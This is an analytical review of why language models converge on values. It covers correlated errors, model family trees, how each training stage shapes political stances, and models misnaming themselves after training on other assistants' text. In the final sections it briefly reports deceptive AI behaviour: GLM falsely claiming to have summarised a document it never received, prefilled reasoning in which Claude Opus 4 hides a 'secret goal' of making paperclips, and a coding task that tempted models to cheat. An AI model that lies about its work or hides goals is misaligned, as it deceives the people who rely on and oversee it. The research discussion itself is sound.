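Anthropologists met this difficulty in the 1880s. Edward Tylor used data on marriage and descent in 350 cultures to argue that societies shift from tracing descent through mothers to tracing it through fathers as they grow more complex. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of these cultures might have borrowed their customs from each other or inherited them from a common source. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) explains that this became known as Galton's problem, and that the biologist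 Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1985 that it also applies to species. Statistical tests that treat related cases as independent make a result look more certain than it is.

The problem also affects the evidence for universal values, since societies that respect property may have learned to do so from a common ancestor or religion.

One way to measure the loss of evidence is to calculate an effective sample size. Suppose $n$ models each estimate a quantity, their errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models correlate at $r$. The variance of their average is

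$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

If the errors were independent, the average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ estimates would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Twenty models whose errors correlate at 0.6 because of common inputs are equivalent to $20/(1+19\times0.6)$, or about 1.6, independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation, which is about 1.67 here.

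Researchers have measured $r$ on tasks with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, models judged whether one sentence follows from another. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts judged labels for products sold online. The last row of the table applies the formula to the forecasting errors from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*.

| Task | Number of judges or forecasters | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
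|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Some of this correlation comes from the questions. On the sentence pairs, ten human annotators were equivalent to about 5.8 independent ones, probably because an ambiguous pair misleads many people at once. Models were considerably less independent than people.

On the sentence pairs, errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies (about 0.39) than between models from the same company (0.44). The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven companies lowered the effective number to 1.9. The gap was larger for product labels (0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them), but most of the correlation remained. If common ancestry explains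 the correlation, much of that ancestry must come from sources that rival companies share, such as web text or published methods.

The formula is easy to misuse because $r$ has to measure shared error, not agreement. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones at identifying software that involves cryptography. It compared the variation in the number of "yes" votes across packages with the variation expected if the models voted independently at the same overall rate. But votes also vary because some packages involve cryptography and others don't. By this method, five models that never made a mistake would count as one, so the 1.6 figure probably understates how independent the tested models were.

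Values have no agreed answer key, so researchers can't calculate $r$ for them in the same way. Putting Huang and colleagues' 0.99 into the formula would count ten models as one, but it would also assume that all their agreement comes from common inputs, which is the point in dispute. The 0.6 for 20 models is an illustration, and researchers can't replace it with a measured figure until they compare models trained on different data.

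### Family trees of language models

Several teams have tried to work out how models are related. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics. They treat a model as a population, the start of a text as a gene, and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. Their recommended settings use 128 text openings, taken from collections of mathematics or code, and sample 32 continuations of each. If $P_1(a\mid g)$ is how often one model continues opening $g$ with $a$, and $P_2(a\mid g)$ is the same for another model, their similarity is

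$$S=\frac{\sum_{g,a}P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,a}P_1(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_{g,a}P_2(a\mid g)^2}}$$

Suppose one model continues "I like" with "tea" 80 per cent of the time and "coffee" 20 per cent. Its similarity is 0.94 to a model with a 60–40 split between tea and coffee, and 0.47 to one with a 20–80 split. Yax and colleagues convert these similarities into distances, then use a standard algorithm to join neighbouring models into a tree.

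One test of the method used five descendants of Mistral 7B whose history was public. With mathematical openings, the inferred family tree matched the true one exactly. With code, it had the right branches but the wrong root. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the method mostly grouped models into their known families.

However, the method also placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models close together, although they come from different organisations. Yax and colleagues point out that each learned from its own version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The method therefore can't distinguish models that share weights from models that share training text, and it might also group models that converged on the same answers from separate text.

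*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 305 models from 153 organisations using the meaning of their replies to 600 prompts. Its method told documented relatives from random pairs correctly 92 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for PhyloLM and 59 per cent for guessing that models are related whenever the same organisation released them. The method worked about as well when the prompts were strings of random words, so it seems to detect general habits of response rather than knowledge of a subject. It still placed Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's outputs near other Qwen models, which suggests that distillation doesn't erase a model's ancestry.

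The resulting tree roughly follows the order of release from 2023 to 2025, even though the method did not use dates. That could reflect descent or changes that the whole industry made at about the same time.

Neither tree can show where a shared value came from, because both group models by how they respond, like a tree that groups animals by whether they fly. Researchers would need a tree based on records of which weights and datasets went into each model. They could then see whether a value appears on only one branch or also on branches with separate histories. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) could help check reported relationships between models, but its method requires partial access to the models' inner workings. Companies rarely publish their full training data, so the most important branches would still be missing.

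### Family, generation and size

*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2026) examines which properties of models predict how similar they are. It compares 43 models from ten families, with between 100 million and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most are transformers, but some have quite different designs.

The models processed 7,700 artificial sentences with relative clauses, such as "the teacher that the boys saw is laughing". For every layer of every model, the researchers measured how much each of 12 features, including clause type and verb choice, contributed to the differences between that layer's representations of the sentences. This gave every model a profile of which features mattered at which depth.

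Release date best predicted how similar two profiles were, followed by model family. Size, amount of training text and number of layers mattered less, and basic design mattered little. In one comparison, a layer of the transformer Pythia-6.9B had a profile close to that of a layer in Mamba-790M, a much smaller model with a different design. The Pythia layer's profile was far from that of a layer in Qwen3-4B, a newer transformer closer to Pythia in size.

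The importance of model family suggests that shared data and methods have a lasting effect. Release date is harder to interpret because Jalouzot and colleagues use it to stand for many changes that happened together, including some in training data that they couldn't measure. Newer models might be alike because they were trained on the same recent text, because their developers read the same papers, or because they are all approaching the best way to represent grammar.

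The similarity across designs fits the Platonic representation hypothesis, but the small effect of size is harder to reconcile with the idea that scale alone makes models converge. But the study doesn't include the largest models, and it concerns grammar. Values could follow a different pattern, particularly because post-training targets them directly.

### Where the analogy fails

A model can have many parents. Developers sometimes merge the weights of two or more models, and even an ordinary model may combine one organisation's web archive, another's example answers and a third's design, so its concern for fairness and its frequent use of certain metaphors could have different origins. Biologists face a similar problem with bacteria, which exchange genes so often that a single tree can't describe their history.

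Copying is also much easier among models than in nature. A company can download a rival's dataset the day it is published and use it in its next model. Genes move between animal lineages so rarely that a family tree is still a good approximation of their ancestry, but copying between model lineages may be routine.

The biggest difference from biological evolution is that people choose the changes. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. If each child of a model changed 10 of its 100 traits at random, it would share 90 with its parent but only about 81 with a sibling. Laufer and colleagues instead found that siblings were more alike than parents and children. They attribute this to fast changes that tend to go in the same direction. For instance, developers often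 take a multilingual model and release a version listed as English-only, so two such versions share a trait that neither inherited.

These comparisons used descriptions of the models, such as their licences, languages and tasks, rather than their behaviour. But values could follow the same pattern. Two assistants built from one base model might agree because both developers wanted the same kind of assistant, even if the base model had no such preference.

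In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) tried to measure the effect of deliberate choice by collecting experiments in which researchers removed or changed part of an AI system. Removing a major component improved performance in 13 per cent of cases, whereas only 1 to 6 per cent of mutations help in the organisms he used for comparison. He attributes the difference to researchers testing changes they expect to work. However, the 13 per cent figure depends heavily on how he gathered the data. None of the 140 results he collected by hand showed an improvement, compared with 15.3 per cent of the 795 that a language model extracted.

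Spiro also lists 14 design features, each invented three to five times by separate groups. One is attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. This repetition may not be convergence, because researchers read one another's papers. Even when he counted only inventions in different fields by people who had never written a paper together, some inventors could still have borrowed the idea, which is Galton's problem again.

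Convergence between AI models may be more like dog breeding than wild evolution. Breeders in several countries could separately produce small, friendly dogs because their customers want them, but this wouldn't show that nature favours such dogs. Similarly, if AI companies all reward the same polite caution, the resulting agreement between models is evidence about the companies and their customers, but little evidence about what models would learn from human writing as a whole.

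## How shared data and training stages set values

If shared bias explains why models agree, their values must become similar at some point in training, and developers could cause this at any stage.

Some developers use the same datasets for pretraining, the first stage of training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) identifies seven datasets that OLMo 3 shares with SmolLM3, an open model from another organisation.

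The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. Many developers use public collections of examples, and some of these collections consist of output from a rival's model. WildChat, for instance, is a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

In preference optimisation, the model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better. Developers may use the same public collections of such pairs, or hire different judges and give them similar instructions. Two companies that both ask for helpful and harmless replies could reward the same caution about abortion, even if their data has no sentence in common.

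Shared data and training stages can explain why models have similar values only if a stage can change a model's values and changes different models in the same direction. Several experiments have tested this, mostly on small open models.

### Political opinions in web text

Ceron and colleagues chose three models whose training data doesn't overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They took a random sample from each corpus and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95 per cent were neutral, usually because they weren't about politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The imbalance was larger in OLMo 3's post-training data, at 6.28 to one in the example answers and 4.46 to one in the preference pairs.

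The positions expressed in the three corpora were also similar on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. Ceron and colleagues compared these positions with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting guides, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. Across the eight issues, the positions of the data and the models correlated at 0.88. Most of the base models already showed this pattern.

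The study makes it unlikely that the opinions come from the quirks of one dataset, since the developers used different datasets and got similar opinions. But all three datasets are mostly in English, and Falcon's and Pythia's both draw on Common Crawl, so the opinions could still come from the quirks of the English-language web rather than from shared structure.

The correlation also doesn't show that a model takes its opinions from its own corpus. The corpora hardly differ in their positions, so OLMo 3 might match Pythia's corpus about as well as its own. To test for that influence, researchers would need models trained on corpora that disagree.

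### Example answers

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning datasets that disagreed in *Value Drifts*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on either WildChat or Alpaca, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers. At many points during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

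On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first 9 per cent of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The datasets differ in the same way. In a sample of WildChat's answers on the 11 topics, 72.3 per cent were neutral, while 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

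Qwen moved in the same direction as Llama on each dataset. A single public dataset can therefore make models from an American and a Chinese company more alike, and WildChat probably does so by passing on GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking a position. However, two models that decline to take sides on immigration may still rank outcomes differently when a researcher forces them to choose.

Example answers can also bring out preferences that a base model already has. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 980 examples, including 30 metaphors on other subjects, and then asked it for metaphors about time, doubt, language, nostalgia and hope. The model had a clear favourite for four of the five subjects, although none of these favourites appeared in the examples. When the researchers added a single example that compared time to a sandwich,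 the model did not adopt the comparison and still compared time to a river in 48 per cent of its answers.

They found similar common metaphors in base models, which have had no post-training. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant might, Llama compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent of theirs. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but each had a different most common comparison for nostalgia (a time machine, a blanket and a ghost).

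Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies convergence but doesn't introduce it. This is too strong, because in their own data fine-tuning did establish the sandwich metaphor after five to seven copies of the example. Existing preferences can't fully explain the immigration results either, since one base model moved in different ways on two datasets. Metaphors may also be a poor guide to values. But the experiment suggests that developers who use different example answers could still get similar assistants if their base models already have similar preferences.

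Post-training can also make models' values less similar. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined whether models let a person's own preferences override the norms of their culture. Post-training made Llama much more likely to allow this and Qwen slightly more likely, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the norms. Llama and Hermes may be another example, since their rankings of outcomes hardly correlated even though they share a base model. Supervised fine-tuning makes models similar only insofar as their developers' example answers are similar.

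### Preference pairs

Bhatia and colleagues continued training their models on two popular collections of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using three algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate model to score replies, then trains the assistant to earn high scores without straying far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and directly makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO, largely stops adjusting the model once the better reply is ahead by a set margin.

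The models' stances mostly stayed the same after supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues call the later change minimal, which is more accurate for abortion than for climate change. On climate change, SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20. Both changes were larger than the one Alpaca had produced on immigration.

The small changes seem to come mainly from the data. The two replies in a pair usually took the same position and differed in length, tone or style, so they provided little signal for changing the model's stance. To test this, the researchers used a Qwen model to write one supportive and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive replies as better, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. PPO had no effect, probably because it penalises departures from the starting model.

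Popular preference datasets are therefore an unlikely source of agreement on contested questions. Companies' private data could have more influence if the replies in each pair express different values, for instance if companies tell judges to reject any reply that takes a political side. No experiment described here varied the judges' instructions, so this part of the mechanism remains a guess.

The later stages may still make models more alike in what they write. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 through post-training. Each model developed its own way of presenting answers during supervised fine-tuning, and afterwards their answers generally grew more similar in meaning.

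### How a small majority grows

Training data that includes opposing views can still make a model one-sided. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with questions from American opinion surveys on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, the researchers built 11 training sets, in which the first group's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

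They measured the result with an agreement score. If $n_D$ of a model's answers match the Democratic majority and $n_R$ match the Republican majority, the score is

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R}$$

The score is the share of answers matching the Democratic majority, among those that matched either party's majority, so 0.5 means the model matches both equally often. After supervised fine-tuning on a set with 60 per cent Democratic answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.72. A 10-point lean in the data had become a 22-point lean in the model. With 40 per cent Democratic answers, the score was 0.26, so the model exaggerated a Republican majority as well.

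Liu and colleagues compared five training paths that all began with supervised fine-tuning. Some continued with DPO, GRPO (which samples several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average), or both. Any stages before the last used balanced data. The table shows how many percentage points the score went beyond the share of answers in the data, averaged over three base models and eight uneven mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. The highest possible average is 25.

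| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.1 | −0.1 |
| Then DPO | 17.1 | −1.0 |
| Then GRPO | 8.8 | −3.8 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | 3.4 | −6.9 |
| Then GRPO, then DPO | 14.3 | −4.7 |

On questions the training hadn't covered, the models still moved towards the majority in the data, but usually by less than the majority's share of the data. Amplification also largely disappeared when the models reasoned in words before answering.

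Amplification could help explain why models so often take the same side on questions that divide people. If two models answer two-option questions independently, and each sides with the same group 80 per cent of the time, they will agree on 68 per cent of the questions ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). In the education experiment, a set in which 80 per cent of the answers came from college graduates produced a score of 0.97. By the same calculation, two models with that score would agree 94 per cent of the time. Two companies whose data leaned moderately in the same direction could therefore produce models that rarely disagree.

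Part of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only the most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60 per cent on every question would score 1. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, the amplification shrank but didn't disappear.

A more serious problem is that the models seem to have learned partly which option numbers to choose. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the trend usually reversed too, so that more Democratic training data led to more Republican answers. If the models had learned only opinions, more Democratic data would still have led to more Democratic answers. The experiment is good evidence that training exaggerates a majority in the data, but weaker evidence that it exaggerates values.

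A preference learned early can outlast later training on more balanced data, depending on the training method. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set brought Llama back to an even score from any starting point. DPO on balanced data left the preference almost intact. When both DPO and GRPO followed the first stage, some strong preferences remained under every mixture the researchers tried.

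### Preferences that pass through unrelated tasks

Liu and colleagues also tested whether distillation passes on preferences when the data contains no opinions. They took pairs of Llama models that favoured opposite groups and had them answer questions about pronouns, academic subjects and school mathematics. They then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on these answers.

The students' preferences moved only slightly toward their teachers'. The agreement scores of paired teachers differed by 62.8 points on average, while those of their students differed by 1.5 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Llama and 5.6 for OLMo. Some of this shift could again come from a habit of choosing certain option numbers, although that is less plausible for students trained on written solutions to math problems. A model trained on solutions from a rival company's model might pick up a trace of that model's preferences,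 but an effect this small couldn't explain the close agreement among leading models.

### Different values from the same preference data

Some differences between models persist even when developers use identical data in the later stages of training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models, which score an assistant's replies during training. Developers usually make one by training an existing language model on preference pairs.

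The researchers took ten leading open reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. They compared words about agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") with words about communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

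Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings to rule out differences in the data. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even that much data didn't close the gap between either family and Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma.

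These reward models started from versions of Llama and Gemma that their developers had already post-trained, so the experiment alone can't show that the difference comes from pretraining. The researchers therefore also checked the base models and found the same split in the probabilities those models gave to the words.

The mathematics of reward training shows why such a difference can last. In the ideal case, training on a reward $r$ turns a starting model $\pi_{\text{start}}$ into

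$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $y$ is an answer, $\beta$ sets the strength of the reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward multiplies the odds between two answers by the same factor in every model. Suppose one model prefers "freedom" to "love" by 4 to 1, another prefers "love" by 4 to 1, and both train on a reward that doubles the odds of "love". The first will still prefer "freedom" by 2 to 1, while the second will prefer "love" by 8 to 1. If the reward multiplies the odds by 100 instead, they will prefer "love" by 25 to 1 and 400 to 1. A strong shared reward can make two models choose alike almost every time, even though their odds still differ by the original factor of 16.

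Christian and colleagues add that the reward model is itself built on a base model. A developer who trains a Gemma assistant with a Llama-based reward model therefore mixes the leanings of both.

This is awkward for both explanations of why models agree. The pretraining data for Llama and Gemma is surely large and varied, so the shared structure account predicts that they would have the same values. If shared bias is the explanation and works mainly through overlapping web text, the two base models shouldn't differ either. The gap between "freedom" and "love" also tended to grow with model size, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities grow more alike as models improve. (The measure gives more weight to probable answers, so it could grow simply because larger models are more confident.)

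But the difference is one of degree. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words, so both groups might rank communion above agency but differ in how strongly they do so. Defenders of shared structure can accept this if they claim only that human data determines the order. One-word answers are also weak evidence of what either group would do when freedom and family conflict.

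### Where agreement can come from

Supervised fine-tuning has the best experimental support as a source of shared bias, because training on the same example answers moved models from different families to the same stance. The similar politics of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia suggest that pretraining can produce agreement too, but it also leaves differences that later stages may not remove. Preference optimisation seems to change stances little when the answers in each pair differ only in style. When they differ in values, it can strengthen a lean or preserve one from an earlier stage, depending on the algorithm.

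Shared bias best explains similar values when developers' example answers show similar preferences, whether because the developers copied those answers or because they wanted the same kind of assistant. Shared structure is a more plausible explanation for preferences that already appear in base models from several developers, though so far those models have all learned from largely the same web data.

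### Small open models and frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and gave them far more concentrated data than a company would. Even Liu and colleagues' most diluted mixture had one opinion in every six examples. Ceron and colleagues counted only about 2.6 per cent of OLMo 3's example answers as leaning left or right. Frontier models also go through much longer reinforcement learning, which could strengthen or weaken early preferences.

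One test on frontier models suggests that supervised fine-tuning is important in setting a model's values. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and a programming task that tempted them to cheat. The researchers had expected later training to matter more, and they warn against assuming that the result holds for other companies' models.

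The comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of supervised fine-tuning, because every version had both. It also measured safety, not how the models rank outcomes. If earlier models trained with reinforcement learning generated some of the example answers, those examples could have passed on the effects of that training.

Larger experiments could settle some of these questions, but no experiment on open models can show whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models on example answers that express similar values.

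## Assistant-written text in pretraining data

Developers can train on a rival's outputs without meaning to. People post their conversations with ChatGPT online, and businesses publish articles that a model wrote. When a developer later collects web pages for pretraining, some of this text ends up in the corpus. The new base model then learns how AI assistants write, which requests they refuse and what they call themselves. Post-training may only need to bring out a character that the model has already learned.

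If several companies pretrain their models on text written by the same few assistants, the models could have similar values because they all learned from those assistants. That would be a form of lateral transfer, and it would fit the shared bias account.

### How a base model learns what an assistant is like

Marks and colleagues think post-training selects and refines one of the characters that a model learns in pretraining, and they count real and fictional AI systems among those characters. In one example, they wrote the first sentence of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which was about not revealing its secret goal. The model then wrote that its goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal, so the model probably learned it from what people have written about AI.

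Assistant-written text could have a large effect even if it makes up a small part of the corpus. Suppose that the human text in developer $i$'s corpus favours one side of a question with probability $h_i$, that assistants favour it with probability $a$, and that assistants wrote a share $q$ of the text the model draws on. A model that reproduces the average favours that side with probability

$$m_i = (1-q)\,h_i + q\,a$$

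so the models of two developers differ by

$$m_1 - m_2 = (1-q)(h_1 - h_2)$$

If the two bodies of human text differ by 40 percentage points and $q$ is 0.24, the models still differ by about 30 points. But a base model predicts text from its context, so when a prompt looks like a chat with an AI, the most relevant text in the corpus is other chats with AIs. Assistants probably wrote most of the replies in those chats. If $q$ is 0.9 for such text, the models differ by only 4 points.

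Refusals show how hard it is to tell what a base model learned from assistant-written text. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to base versions of Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1, which refused 48 per cent of them on average, compared with 90 per cent for their chat versions. LLaMA 1 refused about half, although its web text predates ChatGPT, so a base model can learn to refuse from human writing. But its refusals were short and blunt, while many of Qwen's and Gemma's read like those of a chat assistant. The difference could come from ChatGPT's text, but LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, and Alibaba may have included example instructions in Qwen 1.5's pretraining data, as it did for the next version.

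Other traits appear so early in training that assistant-written text probably contributes little to them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for directions in OLMo 3's internal vectors that correspond to being evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, though humour barely emerged by the end. Adding the early directions to the fully post-trained model still changed its behaviour, which supports the idea that post-training works with characters that already exist. But human writing contains many villains and flatterers, so a model could learn these traits without any assistant-written text.

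### How much of the web assistants write

The best estimate of the scale comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive, covering January 2019 to August 2026. By August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

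Programs that detect AI-written text make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag can be misleading. If a detector catches a fraction $s$ of AI-written pages and wrongly flags a fraction $e$ of human ones, and it flags a fraction $f$ overall, the true share is

$$\theta = \frac{f - e}{s - e}$$

Suppose a detector catches 72 per cent of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of human-written ones. If it flags 26 per cent of all pages, about 32 per cent are actually AI-written. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate correction for detector errors, with two detectors and separate error rates for different kinds of page. They measure false alarms on pages from before 2022, when language models wrote very little of the web.

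Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower share in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study. One detector flagged 10 per cent of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, but over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for pages only in English was 32.8 per cent. Detector errors alone don't seem to explain the gap. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, roughly what Pew's detector showed on older pages, and the same 72 per cent catch rate, correcting for errors would raise Pew's figure to only about 13 per cent. Pew may have used a stricter threshold, which would make the detector miss more AI-written text.

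Neither figure measures how much of a training corpus is AI text. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6 per cent of pages from the most central sites, meaning those that other well-connected sites link to, and on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least central. The share was about 6 per cent on American government and university domains. Developers filter web pages before training and add other sources, so their corpora could contain much less assistant-written text than the web does. Some corpora could also contain more, because some developers add it deliberately. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write part of Qwen2's pretraining data.

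The 24 per cent also includes pages that a person wrote and a model edited. The opinions on those pages may be entirely the person's even if the model changed the wording, so assistants probably account for a smaller share of the values expressed on the web than of its pages.

### Models that claim to be other models

Text written by assistants has affected the names that models give themselves. When researchers asked 190 models questions such as "Who are you?", about 60 per cent gave a wrong name at least once, although the median model did so in under 1 per cent of its answers. Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes called itself DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. Chinese web pages that associate AI assistants with DeepSeek could cause this error, although people often take such errors as evidence of distillation.

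Researchers tested that kind of explanation in a July 2026 experiment. They first counted the names of AI models in several pretraining corpora. OLMo 3's corpus contained 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek. OLMo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model, which had no post-training, called itself GPT in 25.6 per cent of its answers to identity questions and Claude in 4.0 per cent.

The researchers then took 1,000 everyday questions and collected answers from people and from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They removed any example that mentioned an AI or its developer, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model on each set of answers. Afterwards they asked every copy 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

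The copy of OLMo 3 trained on human answers called itself GPT 45.5 per cent of the time, so learning to answer questions was enough to make the model more likely to give that name. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers did so 70.5 per cent of the time. The copy trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers called itself Claude 52.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent after training on human answers. When asked "who do you work for lol", the Claude-trained copy named Anthropic in seven of eight attempts. Training on answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect.

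The base model had apparently learned to associate Claude's writing style with the name Claude, so when it learned to write in that style, it adopted the name too. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found a similar inference under more controlled conditions. They trained GPT-4o on the names of invented chatbots and descriptions of how each behaved, but not on sample conversations. When they then showed the model examples of a chatbot's replies, it could correctly infer the name of at least one chatbot.

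Several results of the 2026 experiment support this explanation. Across nine base models, the effect was larger in those with later training cutoffs. Pythia, whose corpus dates from 2020, didn't become more likely to call itself GPT after training on GPT-4o's answers, while the other eight did. Claims to be Claude rose only in OLMo 3 and later models, and claims to be Gemini only in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The fine-tuned models also tended to name older, better-known versions instead of the one that had written their training answers, as we would expect if they had learned the names from web text.

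The style of the answers mattered more than their content. When another model rewrote Claude's answers in the broken English of a cartoon caveman, leaving the information largely intact, nearly all of the effect disappeared in two of the three models tested. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the rise in claims to be Claude shrank from 66 percentage points to 28.

The effect was much less regular in models that had already been post-trained, perhaps because some developers train their models to give the right name. The researchers ran each setup only once, so small differences between models may be noise.

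### A new name without new values

The same researchers used a post-trained Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion parameters to check whether a model that takes Claude's name also takes its opinions. After training on Claude's everyday answers, the model called itself Claude 40.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.0 per cent after training on human answers. They then asked it 20 questions about politically sensitive Chinese topics, five times each.

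Its positions stayed close to those of the Chinese government. In all five answers about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 called Taiwan's status "complex and contested". Claude almost never asserted the Chinese government's position across the 20 questions.

The result shows that style and name can spread without values, so a model that introduces itself as Claude may not share Claude's values. But this was a hard test for value transfer, because a Chinese developer has strong reasons to train these positions firmly into its models, and the 1,000 everyday answers contained no sign of Claude's views on China. Preferences that Alibaba didn't deliberately train might have transferred more easily, but the researchers didn't test any.

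Another model's positions did change with its name. *Unprompted, Kimi K3 claimed to be Claude in 40% of direct queries* describes tests on seven models in which researchers added a single line assigning an identity, such as "You are Claude". The Chinese model GLM 5.2 normally gave uncensored answers to 17 per cent of questions about restricted topics, but to 85 per cent when told it was Claude. GLM therefore seems to have learned at least two characters with different political behaviour. A Qwen model gave no uncensored answers under any identity, so its positions don't depend on which character it plays.

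GLM's version of Claude was partly a caricature. GLM used the phrase "I appreciate" in 11 per cent of its replies to a set of test scenarios when it was given no identity, and in 61 per cent when it was told it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the phrase in 1 per cent of its replies to the same scenarios.

Telling GLM it was Claude made it lie less, but so did other prompts. In one of five scenarios, a hiring manager asks the model whether it has finished summarising a document it never received, and says that only candidates who answer yes will get the job. Across the five scenarios, GLM lied 63 to 69 per cent of the time with no instructions and 22 per cent when told it was Claude. The rate was between 20 and 40 per cent when it was told it was ChatGPT, GLM or simply a helpful assistant, and 43 per cent when the prompt contained only the date.

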